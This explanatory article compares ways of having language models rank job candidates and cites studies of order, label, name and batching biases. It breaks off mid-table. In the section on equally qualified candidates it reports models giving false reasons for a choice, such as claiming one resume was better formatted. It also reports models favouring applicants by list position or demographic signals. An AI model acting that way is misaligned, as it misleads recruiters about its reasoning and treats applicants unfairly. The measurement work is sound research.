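# Order and Comparison Biases When Language Models Rank Job Candidates

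## Ways of asking a language model to judge job candidates

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a job advertisement and a resume and judge how well they match. Employers use these models, and products built on them, to shortlist applicants. The model can judge each applicant separately, or it can compare several and choose among them. When it compares applicants, its choice may depend on factors irrelevant to the job, such as which resume came first, whether an applicant was labeled "A" or "B", and who else was in the group. Researchers found these order and comparison biases in multiple-choice tests and in the ranking of search results before they looked for them in hiring.

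Much depends on the prompt, meaning the text that a person or a program sends to the model.

### Four prompts for one vacancy

Suppose a water utility wants a maintenance planner to decide which repair crew goes where and when. It advertises for someone with three years of scheduling experience and familiarity with maintenance software, preferably with knowledge of pumps. Three people apply. Ruth Calloway has scheduled mechanics at a bus depot for five years and knows the software well, but has never worked with pumps. Tom Berger has spent three years as a planner at another water utility, where his work included pumps. Helen Ostrow has repaired pumps for eight years and has done scheduling for one year.

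Under individual scoring, the prompt contains the advertisement and a single resume. It might end with "Rate this applicant's fit from 1 to 10" or "Should we interview this applicant? Answer yes or no." A program sends three prompts, one per applicant. Calloway's score cannot depend on Berger's resume, because Calloway's prompt does not include it. The technical literature calls this format pointwise.

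In pairwise comparison, each prompt contains the job advertisement followed by two resumes, and the model picks the stronger applicant, A or B. Three applicants make three pairs, so the program again sends three prompts.

In listwise ranking, a single prompt contains all three resumes, each with a number, and the model returns the whole order, for example [2] > [1] > [3]. In setwise selection, the model also sees a group, usually of three or more, but returns only the number of the best candidate. To find second place, the program removes the winner and prompts the model again.

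Whoever writes a comparative prompt must also decide whether a model that finds no difference between candidates has to name a winner (forced choice) or may abstain by declaring a tie or declining to choose. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two cases separately because many real systems have to produce a definite ranking.

### From answers to a shortlist

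When the model scores each candidate separately, the program only has to sort the scores. Berger gets 8, Calloway 7 and Ostrow 5, and the utility interviews the highest scorers first. Some employers set a cut-off instead. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a score below the cut-off can mean rejection before any recruiter has looked at their application.

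Scoring a hundred applicants with whole numbers from 1 to 10 produces many ties. A finer score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, describe the usual method for a yes-or-no prompt. If the model answers yes, the score is 1 plus the probability of "yes". If it answers no, the score is 1 minus the probability of "no". A yes at 0.9 scores 1.9, a yes at 0.7 scores 1.7, and a no at 0.6 scores 0.4. Every yes ranks above every no. This method requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial interfaces do not provide.

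Pairwise answers turn into a ranking by counting wins. Qin and colleagues, a team at Google, put each pair to the model twice, with the places exchanged. A candidate who wins both times gets one point. If the two answers conflict, each candidate gets half a point. Candidate i's score is then

s(i) = (number of rivals i beats in both orders) + 0.5 × (number of rivals with whom the answers conflict).

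Suppose Berger and Calloway each beat Ostrow in both orders, but between Berger and Calloway the model picks whoever comes first. Berger and Calloway then finish on 1.5 points each and Ostrow on 0. Qin and colleagues break such ties using the list's original order. In their experiments that order came from a keyword search, so it carried some information about quality, but an employer's list might just be sorted by application date.

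The comparative prompts come from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where the model ranks short passages of text for a search query instead of applicants for a job. The listwise prompt came first, in spring 2023. Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called RankGPT in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a similar one at about the same time in *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model*. Both teams gave the model a list of passages with identifiers and asked for the identifiers in ranked order.

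The models of that year could not take a hundred passages in one prompt, so Sun and colleagues moved a 20-passage window up the list from the bottom. The model first orders places 81 to 100. The window then moves up ten places, to 71 to 90, and so includes the ten best passages from the previous round. The ninth and last prompt covers places 1 to 20. If the passages were job applicants, one who started in place 95 would have to finish in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the last one, while one who started in place 5 would be ranked only once, in that last window.

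Qin and colleagues introduced pairwise ranking prompting in June 2023. That October, Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced setwise selection to reduce the number of calls to the model, in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, which appeared at a conference in 2024. Qin and colleagues had already avoided asking about every pair by using a standard sorting procedure called heapsort. It arranges the candidates in a tree, compares only those directly above and below one another, and moves each winner up. When no candidate can move up any further, the one at the top takes first place and leaves the tree, and a few more comparisons find the runner-up. Zhuang and colleagues kept the tree but had the model pick the best of three candidates at each step instead of the better of two. This roughly halved the number of calls needed to find the ten best of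 100 passages, from about 230 or 240 to about 125.

Two years later, *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) still lists the same four formats, pointwise, pairwise, listwise and setwise prompting, as the dominant approaches. But prompts can now hold more text. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models all 100 passages at once and asked for the best, then for the best of the remaining 99, and so on. They used the original search scores to order the last pair, so the full ranking took 98 calls. Asking for the best and the worst together reduces that to 50.

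For 100 applicants, the numbers work out as follows. The third column counts a resume again each time it appears in a prompt.

| Procedure | Calls to the model | Resumes read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scoring | 100 | 100 | full ranking |
| Pairwise, every pair once | 4,950 | 9,900 | full ranking |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 9,900 | 19,800 | full ranking |
| Listwise, everyone in one prompt | 1 | 100 | full ranking |
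| Listwise, one pass with windows of 20 (Sun and colleagues) | 9 | 180 | top ten |
| Setwise, three at a time (Zhuang and colleagues) | about 125 | about 375 | top ten |
| Setwise, whole pool, best only (Li and colleagues) | 98 | 5,047 | full ranking |
| Setwise, whole pool, best and worst (Li and colleagues) | 50 | 2,550 | full ranking |

The 4,950 is 100 × 99 / 2, the number of pairs among 100 people. The listwise and setwise counts depend heavily on the set-up. When Zhuang and colleagues ran the listwise method themselves, they needed 245 calls because their models could hold only four passages at a time. Moving up the list once took 49 windows, and they did this five times to bring ten good passages to the top.

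A method that makes few calls can still process a lot of text, since a single call may contain a hundred resumes. Li and colleagues measured about 507,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per search query for their best-only method and 255,000 for best-and-worst. The older three-at-a-time method used about 69,000 on the same data, though it found only the top ten. Comparing every pair in both orders uses far more. Zhuang and colleagues counted 3 million prompt tokens for it, against 16,000 for individual yes-or-no scoring, and they had cut each passage to 128 tokens, whereas most resumes are several times longer.

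### Place, label and name

In the water utility example, suppose the prompt shows "Candidate A: Ruth Calloway", then "Candidate B: Tom Berger", and the model picks Calloway. Her experience may be the reason, but her position in the list, the letter A, or the name on her resume could also have affected the choice. A careless tester will mistake one of these effects for another.

*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) defines position bias and label bias for lists of applicants. Position bias is a tendency to favour candidates at certain places in the prompt. Label bias, which the paper calls token bias, is a tendency to favour certain identifiers, such as "A" over "B", regardless of which candidates they are assigned to. In a quiz with short answers, the model could write out its answer instead of giving a label. Du and Liu point out that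 this is impractical with resumes, which are too long to repeat, so every candidate needs an identifier. Using the applicants' own names as identifiers would mix label bias with any bias about the names themselves.

The obvious check is to show Berger first and Calloway second. If the program also assigns letters from the top, Berger becomes Candidate A. If the model then switches to Berger, neither the resume nor the name can have decided both answers. But because position and label changed together, the result doesn't show whether the model tends to pick the first candidate or the one labeled A.

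Separating the effects of position, letter, name and resume takes eight prompts (2 × 2 × 2) for each pair of resumes, because either resume can come first, the first one can be labeled A or B, and the name Calloway can go on either resume. If a model always picks the first candidate, its choice will be first in all eight prompts, but will have the letter A in only four, the name Calloway in four and each resume in four. If a model always picks A, its choice will have that letter in all eight prompts and each of the other features in four. The simpler two-prompt swap cannot distinguish these two models.

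Names can affect a model's choice even when they don't suggest a difference in gender or ethnicity. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) gave three models from 2024 pairs of similar resumes under common white American names of the same gender. They swapped both the names and the order of the resumes, for 768 comparisons in a full round. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons (64%). Both names appeared on the same resumes and in the same positions, so neither the resumes nor their order can explain the gap. Because each name came with its own invented address and email account, Yin and colleagues also ran comparisons in which they swapped only the names.

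Had they always put Taylor on one resume and Harris on the other, the same 64% would have looked like a judgment about qualifications.

### The swap test and its measures

A swap test gives the model the same comparison twice, reversing the order of the candidates the second time. For example, a test might use 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants. Showing each pair in both orders produces 200 answers, and under forced choice every answer names a winner. The model might pick the first candidate shown in 127 of the 200.

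The first-place selection rate is then 127/200, or 63.5%. If place made no difference, the rate would be about 50% however strongly the model favoured some applicants over others, because every applicant stands first once and second once. A rate above 50% points to primacy bias, a tendency to pick the first candidate, and a rate below 50% points to recency bias, a tendency to pick the last. If the first candidate always has the same label, part of either effect may be label bias. To check whether chance could explain the gap, researchers use a binomial test, which gives the probability that 200 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. For 127 heads, that probability is about 2 in 10,000.

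That probability says little about how large the bias is. With 1,270 first-place picks in 2,000 answers the rate would be the same and the probability vastly smaller. For size, Yin and colleagues report Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√p₀)

Here p is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and the angles are in radians. With p = 0.635 and p₀ = 0.5, h is 1.844 − 1.571, or about 0.27. The formula uses the arcsine because ten percentage points mean more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Going from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.20, while going from 85% to 95% gives 0.34. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who devised the measure, suggested reading 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The preference for Christopher Taylor has an h of 0.29, so the invented place effect is about as strong as the real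 name effect.

A further measure counts pairs instead of answers. It is the share of pairs whose winner survives the swap, that is, the pairs in which the model picks the same applicant both times. One might expect to be able to work it out from the 63.5%, but that rate leaves it almost entirely open. Call F the number of pairs in which the first candidate wins both times, S the number in which the second wins both times, and C the number in which the same applicant wins both times. Each pair in F adds two first-place picks, each pair in C adds one, and the pairs in S add none. So

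2F + C = 127 and F + S + C = 100, which together give F − S = 27.

If S is zero, 27 of the 100 pairs flip when the order is swapped and 73 survive, meaning they keep the same winner. But F = 60, S = 33 and C = 7 gives the same first-place rate, even though the order then decides 93 pairs. The rates match because the pairs that favour the first candidate and those that favour the second largely cancel out. A study that reports only the first-place rate can therefore miss most of the instability. The survival share does not show which position benefits.

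Repeating a prompt helps only at some values of temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. At 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so fifty repeats provide little more information than one. At 1, the answers vary, and Yin and colleagues treat each one as a separate sample.

Three candidates can appear in six orders, and Yin and colleagues tested all six for every trio. Across those orders, a model with no order bias would choose the candidate in each position a third of the time. Ten candidates can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so researchers studying listwise ranking can test only a sample.

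### What employers use

Nobody outside the companies has a good count of how many employers use a general-purpose model to judge resumes in any of these ways. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller firms use such models without modification, and add that business secrecy prevents reliable statistics. Most available figures measure something else. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation from July 2026, repeats an estimate that 90% of employers use automation to prioritise, rank or deselect candidates, but this covers any automated or algorithmic system, with or without a language model. SHRM (2026), the American association of human resources professionals, reports that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. The gap is so large that the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

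The most solid recent evidence on actual practice comes from Britain. For its March 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*, the regulator ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers tended to use automated tools early, before applicants had any direct contact with a person, and one use was to score and rank applicants from their CVs. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably letting the software decide on its own at some stage, even where they believed a person was deciding. These employers had volunteered to talk, so they may well be more careful than most. The report covers automated tools in general, including games and personality tests, and gives no separate figure for language models.

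Outsiders usually cannot tell which prompt format a commercial tool uses. According to ICO's *Key findings*, employers often gave candidates only general information about a tool, or a link to somebody else's privacy policy. Most systems in the research literature score one resume at a time, as Du and Liu note, and commercial products may do the same. Privacy International tested two commercial products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Both give each applicant a match score, and Talenteria says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening. The investigators found little or no explanation of how either product calculates its score. It could come from scoring each applicant individually or from counting wins in pairwise comparisons, and a recruiter would see the same thing either way.

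## The case for comparing candidates side by side

An employer with one vacancy has to choose among the applicants. Knowing that one of them scored 7 out of 10 doesn't help without the other scores, and even then several applicants may be tied at 7. One argument for comparing candidates side by side is therefore that it asks the model to make the same choice the employer has to make. Another is that people and models can judge which of two things is better more reliably than they can score either one.

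### Why relative judgments might be better

Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose law of comparative judgment (1927) derives a scale from many choices between two items. In exam research, an examiner reads two scripts and picks the better one. According to *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks*, supporters argue that this works because people are better at relative than absolute judgments.

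Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. They found that any advantage of comparison over marking could come from the number of judgments rather than from comparison itself. A marker usually reads an essay once, while examiners in a comparative exercise judge the same essay many times.

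Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2015), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that human evaluators relied more on individual performance and less on group stereotypes when they judged candidates jointly rather than separately. If language models behaved the same way, comparing candidates side by side would be fairer as well as more accurate.

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for having language models compare texts in pairs. Models scored stories and summaries that people had also scored, and the distributions of scores were quite different. If the models were merely more generous than people, matching their overall distribution to the human one would close most of the gap. This correction cut the average error on the stories from 1.62 points to 1.16, but raised it on the summaries from 0.78 to 0.86. The paper concludes that models and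 people have different standards for what deserves a 3 or a 4, and that rescaling cannot fix this. A model can choose between two texts without deciding what deserves a 4. Developers also train chat models partly on people's choices between two answers, so a pairwise prompt is closer to the training task.

Individual scores also bunch together. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, select papers from 7,158 conference submissions. When it rated papers one at a time, most got a 6 or a 7, and the papers it selected averaged 11.4 citations, against 8.6 for a random selection. When it compared papers in pairs, its selection averaged 20.0 citations, slightly more than the 19.4 for papers human reviewers had accepted.

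Benton and Gallacher's explanation fits this result too. The citation average kept rising until the model had made more than 100,000 comparisons, with each paper appearing in about 28 of them, while the rating method used three reviews and a summary per paper. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the pairwise selection was close to random.

In a newer test, pairwise comparison ranked papers no better than individual scoring. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had the same model judge the abstracts of 232 papers by both methods. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.42 for individual scoring and 0.41 for pairwise comparison, which used five times as many calls. With a fixed cut-off of 6, individual scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, against 66.4% for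 pairwise comparison. But moving the cut-off so that the model rejected the right share of papers fixed this, and in a run on 11,513 papers individual scoring then agreed with the reviewers slightly better than pairwise comparison did.

An employer with a cut-off could make the same adjustment. But a cut-off can't pick out the best 20 applicants if more than 20 tie for the top score, as 87 of the 232 papers did.

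A tie in the scores does not mean that the model finds the candidates equal. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and in 7,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 59.8% of the pairs tied. Under pairwise comparison, with a tie allowed, only 3.9% did. Landesberg measured the benefit as

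recovery = (quality of the model's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of perfect picks − quality of random picks).

Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In pairs with tied scores but different reference ratings, the pairwise choice was right 78.5% of the time, so the model could detect differences that its scores did not show.

This is the best evidence for the tie argument, but it has limits. A stricter test used four answers per question and counted all the text processed. Comparing every pair then did worse than individual scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Coarse scoring may also be a weakness of particular models. On a separate sample of 500 questions, individual scores from the newer GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible gain in choosing among four answers.

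Scores can also drift if the employer rewords the prompt or the vendor updates the model, so a 7 in March may not mean the same as a 7 in May. Two resumes in the same prompt are at least held to the same standard. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument on the condition that the model's pairwise preferences are reasonably consistent. Scores vary even when the prompt and model stay the same. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated the same answer ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the most common one. If most applicants are within a point of each other, a one-point variation can reorder them.

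### Resumes with a known better candidate

None of these experiments used resumes, for which the right answer is hard to determine. Recruiters' past decisions are a poor benchmark because recruiters make mistakes and have biases of their own. Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing pairs in which one candidate is better by design.

They collected 186 job advertisements in 25 categories, mostly technology and sales, and split each into required and preferred qualifications. A language model then wrote a base resume with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They created better candidates by adding k randomly chosen preferred qualifications to the base resume, and worse candidates by removing k required ones. For the water utility's planner, the base resume would show three years of scheduling and knowledge of the software. Adding the pump qualification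 would make the candidate better, and removing the software knowledge would make the candidate worse, with k = 1 in both cases.

The rule behind this uses sets. Let R(c) be the qualifications of candidate c that matter for the job. Candidate c is better than candidate d if R(c) contains everything in R(d) and something more. The two are equal if R(c) = R(d). A valid screener should pick the better candidate in unequal pairs and abstain in equal ones, which gives two measures:

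criterion validity = (unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate) / (all unequal pairs)

discriminant validity = (equal pairs in which the model abstains) / (all equal pairs)

The two have to be read together. A model that always abstained would score 1 on discriminant validity and 0 on criterion validity.

The prompt included the job description, two resumes and an instruction not to favour the first candidate for being first. The model could answer "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of resumes, in case a model preferred its own writing. Models did not consistently do so, but Claude's resumes were generally harder to tell apart. Each cell in the table gives criterion validity on Gemini's resumes first, then on Claude's.

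| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Share of errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 88% |
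| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 94% |

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025. The larger and newer ones generally did better, so a current model would probably beat these figures.

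For the median model, 93% of errors were abstentions. If that share also holds at k = 1, GPT-4o-mini picked the worse candidate in only about 4% of Claude's pairs and declined to choose in about 46%, while Claude Sonnet 4 picked the worse candidate in about 1%. GPT-4o-mini would then be more useful at k = 1 than a comparison with a coin toss, which would score 0.50, suggests. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made mostly wrong choices rather than abstentions.

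Whether an abstention is a serious mistake depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as missing a real difference when people agree that one option is better, and as appropriate when people do not commit either. For some of Castleman and colleagues' pairs, a tie looks appropriate. In one, the better resume differed only by a summary line about technical curiosity and passion for new internet technologies. Six of nine models abstained, and many recruiters might do the same. In another, the advertisement asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One resume listed a Harvard computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. That looks like a worse mistake, though the advertisement does accept experience in place of a degree.

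The models did worse, on average, with real resumes. Castleman and colleagues took anonymised resumes that job seekers had posted on Reddit, filled in any missing required qualifications, and then added or removed k as before. For software engineers, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average and abstentions on unequal pairs rose by 0.10. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for about a third of the fall in validity, dropping from 0.72 to 0.43. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 0.97 to 0.92, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not drop. The sample was small, with ten resumes for each of two occupations.

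No model in the study scored the same resumes one at a time, so the results show that pairwise comparison often works, but not that it works better than individual scoring. Chen and Xiao (2026) ran the closest available test in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They gave small open models one resume at a time and checked whether the stronger candidate got the higher score. Llama 3.1 8B scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, which is within its range of 64% to 81% in Castleman and colleagues' pairwise test. This is weak evidence because the resumes and the gaps between candidates were different, but it doesn't suggest that comparison has a large advantage.

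### Equally qualified candidates

Castleman and colleagues created the equal pairs by rewording a base resume without changing its qualifications, then giving the two versions different demographic signals. In some pairs, the only signal was a name typical of Black or white men or women. Others mentioned the group explicitly, through an award or a professional association.

The best models usually recognised the tie. For software engineers, discriminant validity was 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.37 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. For nurse practitioners, GPT-5's score fell to 0.84. When models chose a candidate, they sometimes gave false reasons, such as that one resume was better formatted when both had much the same format.

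The wording of the prompt also affected whether the models called a tie or chose a candidate. Rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's discriminant validity from 0.95 to 0.72. Another rephrasing made Gemma more likely to abstain in all comparisons, which raised its discriminant validity from 0.37 to 0.89 but lowered its criterion validity from 0.96 to 0.69.

When the models' choices were not neutral, they mostly disadvantaged white men. When resumes listed awards and associations, models that could abstain picked white men over equal rivals 14% of the time, compared with 22% for white women, 24% for Black men and 25% for Black women. With names alone, all four rates were between 10% and 12%. When forced to choose, models again selected white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, and the pattern weakened or reversed for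 a sales job that required German. Castleman and colleagues suspect that training against bias has overcorrected.

The awards may be part of the explanation. One signal for white men was a prize from a "European Men's Professional Association", which a resume reader would find much stranger than a prize for women in computing.

The results by race also need careful reading. Castleman and colleagues report that for nurse practitioners, GPT-4o-mini chose the Black candidate in 42% of equal pairs and the white candidate in 21%. For software engineers, they report that models tended to choose the white candidate, but every figure is identical to the corresponding figure in the comparison of men and women, so one set is probably a copying error.

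### From pairs to a whole pool

Employers rarely have only two applicants, but Castleman and colleagues argue that pairwise validity is enough to rank any number of them. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. Valid choices, they say, guarantee that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Without such loops, the candidates can always be lined up so that every arrow points down the line, and a standard sorting procedure will find such an order.

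That is true if the rule applies to every pair, but it applies only when one candidate has everything the other has. Suppose each of the water utility's three criteria is either met or not. Calloway's resume shows scheduling and software, Berger's shows scheduling and pumps, and Ostrow's shows only pumps. The rule requires Berger to beat Ostrow, but it doesn't settle the other two pairs. A model could therefore follow the rule and still pick Berger over Ostrow, Ostrow over Calloway and Calloway over Berger, which leaves nobody in first place. Liu and colleagues warned in 2024 that models' choices need not be transitive: a model may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

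Pairs without a right answer quickly become the majority. Suppose there are n qualifications and each candidate has each one with probability one half, independently. The chance that one of two candidates has everything the other has is

2 × (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ.

The rule covers 44% of pairs when there are five qualifications and 11% when there are ten. Real candidates who are strong in one area tend to be strong in others, which raises the share, but a job with ten criteria will still produce many pairs that the rule does not cover.

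Statistical methods can produce a ranking even from inconsistent choices. Zhang and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues both used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate i a strength θᵢ and assumes

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

It then finds the strengths that best fit the observed results. From the three choices above, it would give Calloway, Berger and Ostrow equal strengths, which is reasonable but doesn't help the utility choose among them.

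Even where the rule applies, imperfect validity can cause a model to miss the best candidate. Claude Sonnet 4's validity averaged 0.96 across the table. If the best of ten candidates must beat all nine rivals and the errors are independent, the model gets all nine comparisons right 69% of the time (0.96⁹). Counting wins reduces this problem, since the best candidate can lose once and still finish first.

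It is harder to decide how a model should weigh one strength against another. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used 10,800 invented profiles of freelance developers to measure how Gemini 2.0 Flash does this. On a ten-point scale, too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, a lack of any track record on the freelance platform by 1.2, and clearly the wrong technical skills by 0.7. So a veteran with the wrong skills would outscore a junior with the right ones. The model also marked candidates down for charging less than the client had offered, although a client on a tight budget might prefer a lower rate. In some cases it did so because it treated the low rate as a sign of inexperience.

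These are individual scores. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model compare profiles side by side, skills and demographic characteristics both counted for more. Comparison can therefore change how much weight the model gives each attribute, and a test built on nested qualifications would not detect this change.

The test also doesn't establish that the model would make the same choice if the resumes were reordered. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order but did not run a swap test. If order decides a pair, a random order gives the wrong answer half the time. Claude Sonnet 4's highest error rate was 13%, so order could have decided up to 26% of pairs. At k = 3 its error rate was 1%, so order could have decided at most 2%. These limits apply when the model can abstain. The study gives no comparable accuracy table for forced choice.

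An employer who relies on comparison needs the model to choose the better candidate regardless of the order in which the two appear, and to keep ranking that candidate higher when other applicants are added. Every prompt in the study contained exactly two resumes, so the study did not test the effect of adding a third.

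## The case for scoring each candidate alone

When a prompt contains only one resume, the model cannot favour a candidate for being listed first or last. This is the main argument for scoring candidates individually, and it applies to any model, though the benefit depends on how good the scores are.

### Why order and rivals drop out

Chen and Xiao scored resumes one at a time partly to avoid order effects, and they write the procedure as two steps. Applicant i gets a score that depends only on the resume rᵢ and the job's requirements q:

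sᵢ = f(rᵢ, q)

Once both scores exist, the program compares applicants i and j by subtraction:

D(i, j) = sign(sᵢ − sⱼ) = sign(f(rᵢ, q) − f(rⱼ, q))

A positive result puts i ahead. The right-hand side depends only on the two resumes and the job, not on the order in which the program sent the prompts or on anyone else's resume. If Berger scores 8 and Calloway 7, Berger stays ahead whether his resume went in first or last, and however many people applied. Loops are also impossible, because if Berger scores above Ostrow and Ostrow above Calloway, Berger must score above Calloway.

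Randomness only slightly weakens the case for scoring each candidate alone. At a temperature above 0, the same resume can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, but the probability of each score still depends only on the resume and the job.

The pool can still affect who gets an interview. If the water utility has two interview slots and a fourth applicant scores 9, Calloway misses out, although her score hasn't changed. Ties are more awkward, because if two applicants both score 7 and the program keeps them in order of application, the program ranks the earlier applicant higher even though the model scored them equally.

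Even when a prompt contains only one resume, the order in which it lists the possible scores may affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a five-point scale with a description of each score, and rearranged the descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A model without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first. Changing the order of the scale changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. An employer who keeps the scale in the same order at least exposes every applicant to the same bias.

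### When scores stop being independent

The derivation requires a separate prompt for each resume, which means sending the job advertisement again every time. Putting 25 resumes in one prompt and asking for 25 scores avoids this repetition, and the output looks like individual scoring. But the model scores the twelfth applicant with all the other resumes and the earlier scores in its context.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured the effect on material other than job applications. Five small open models judged whether social media comments were harmful and graded students' short answers, with 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Sorting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes such as rewording the instruction did. For four somewhat larger models, the range was 6% to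 15%. Accuracy hardly changed because some items went up while others went down, so an employer who checked only accuracy would not notice the effect.

Taking a majority vote over nine shuffles of each batch still left 52% to 60% of the changes, because each item shared a batch with the same other items every time.

Cut-offs make the problem worse. Suppose the other items in the prompt account for a share D of the variation in the model's underlying scores, and the cut-off sits at the median. Under the normal distribution that Xie and Alanwar assume, the share of decisions that flip between two random batches is

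arccos(1 − D) / π.

When D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions flip, rising to 14.4% when D is 10%. An influence that looks negligible in the scores can therefore change a noticeable number of rejections. On an easy task, turning product reviews into star ratings, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. Resumes close to a cut-off are probably more like the harder tasks. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt and storing the part that all prompts share, so the provider doesn't reprocess it each time.

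Earlier answers in a conversation also affect later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about program code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the chance of a given answer by about five percentage points on average, and the shift was about twice as large for items on which the model was already unsure as for the rest. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Temkit concludes that models drift towards their earlier answers, although the paper's formula and the signs of its results imply opposite directions. A shift in either direction means that the model does not judge each item independently. Starting a new conversation for every item avoids this problem.

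*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) deals with a different leak, in which an earlier score for the same work stays in the prompt. This could happen in hiring if someone reapplies and the system includes their previous score in their record.

### Length, tone and polish

The best-known argument that comparing candidates can give worse judgments than scoring each alone comes from *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's example, an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for an engineering post may pick Alice because she speaks more fluently, although Bob has stronger technical skills. Seeing the two together draws attention to their most visible differences. Language models are known to favor long answers and an authoritative tone, and Jeong and colleagues argue that comparison magnifies this bias.

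The tests used two collections of paired chatbot answers. The first has 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer followed the user's instruction and the other looked better but did not. The second has ordinary pairs from a standard chatbot test, with 1,131 human judgments. The table gives the percentage of the models' judgments that matched the human choice, for the four OpenAI models that took every test. PREPAIR is a hybrid method.

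| Model | Misleading: individual | Misleading: pairwise | Misleading: PREPAIR | Ordinary: individual | Ordinary: pairwise | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
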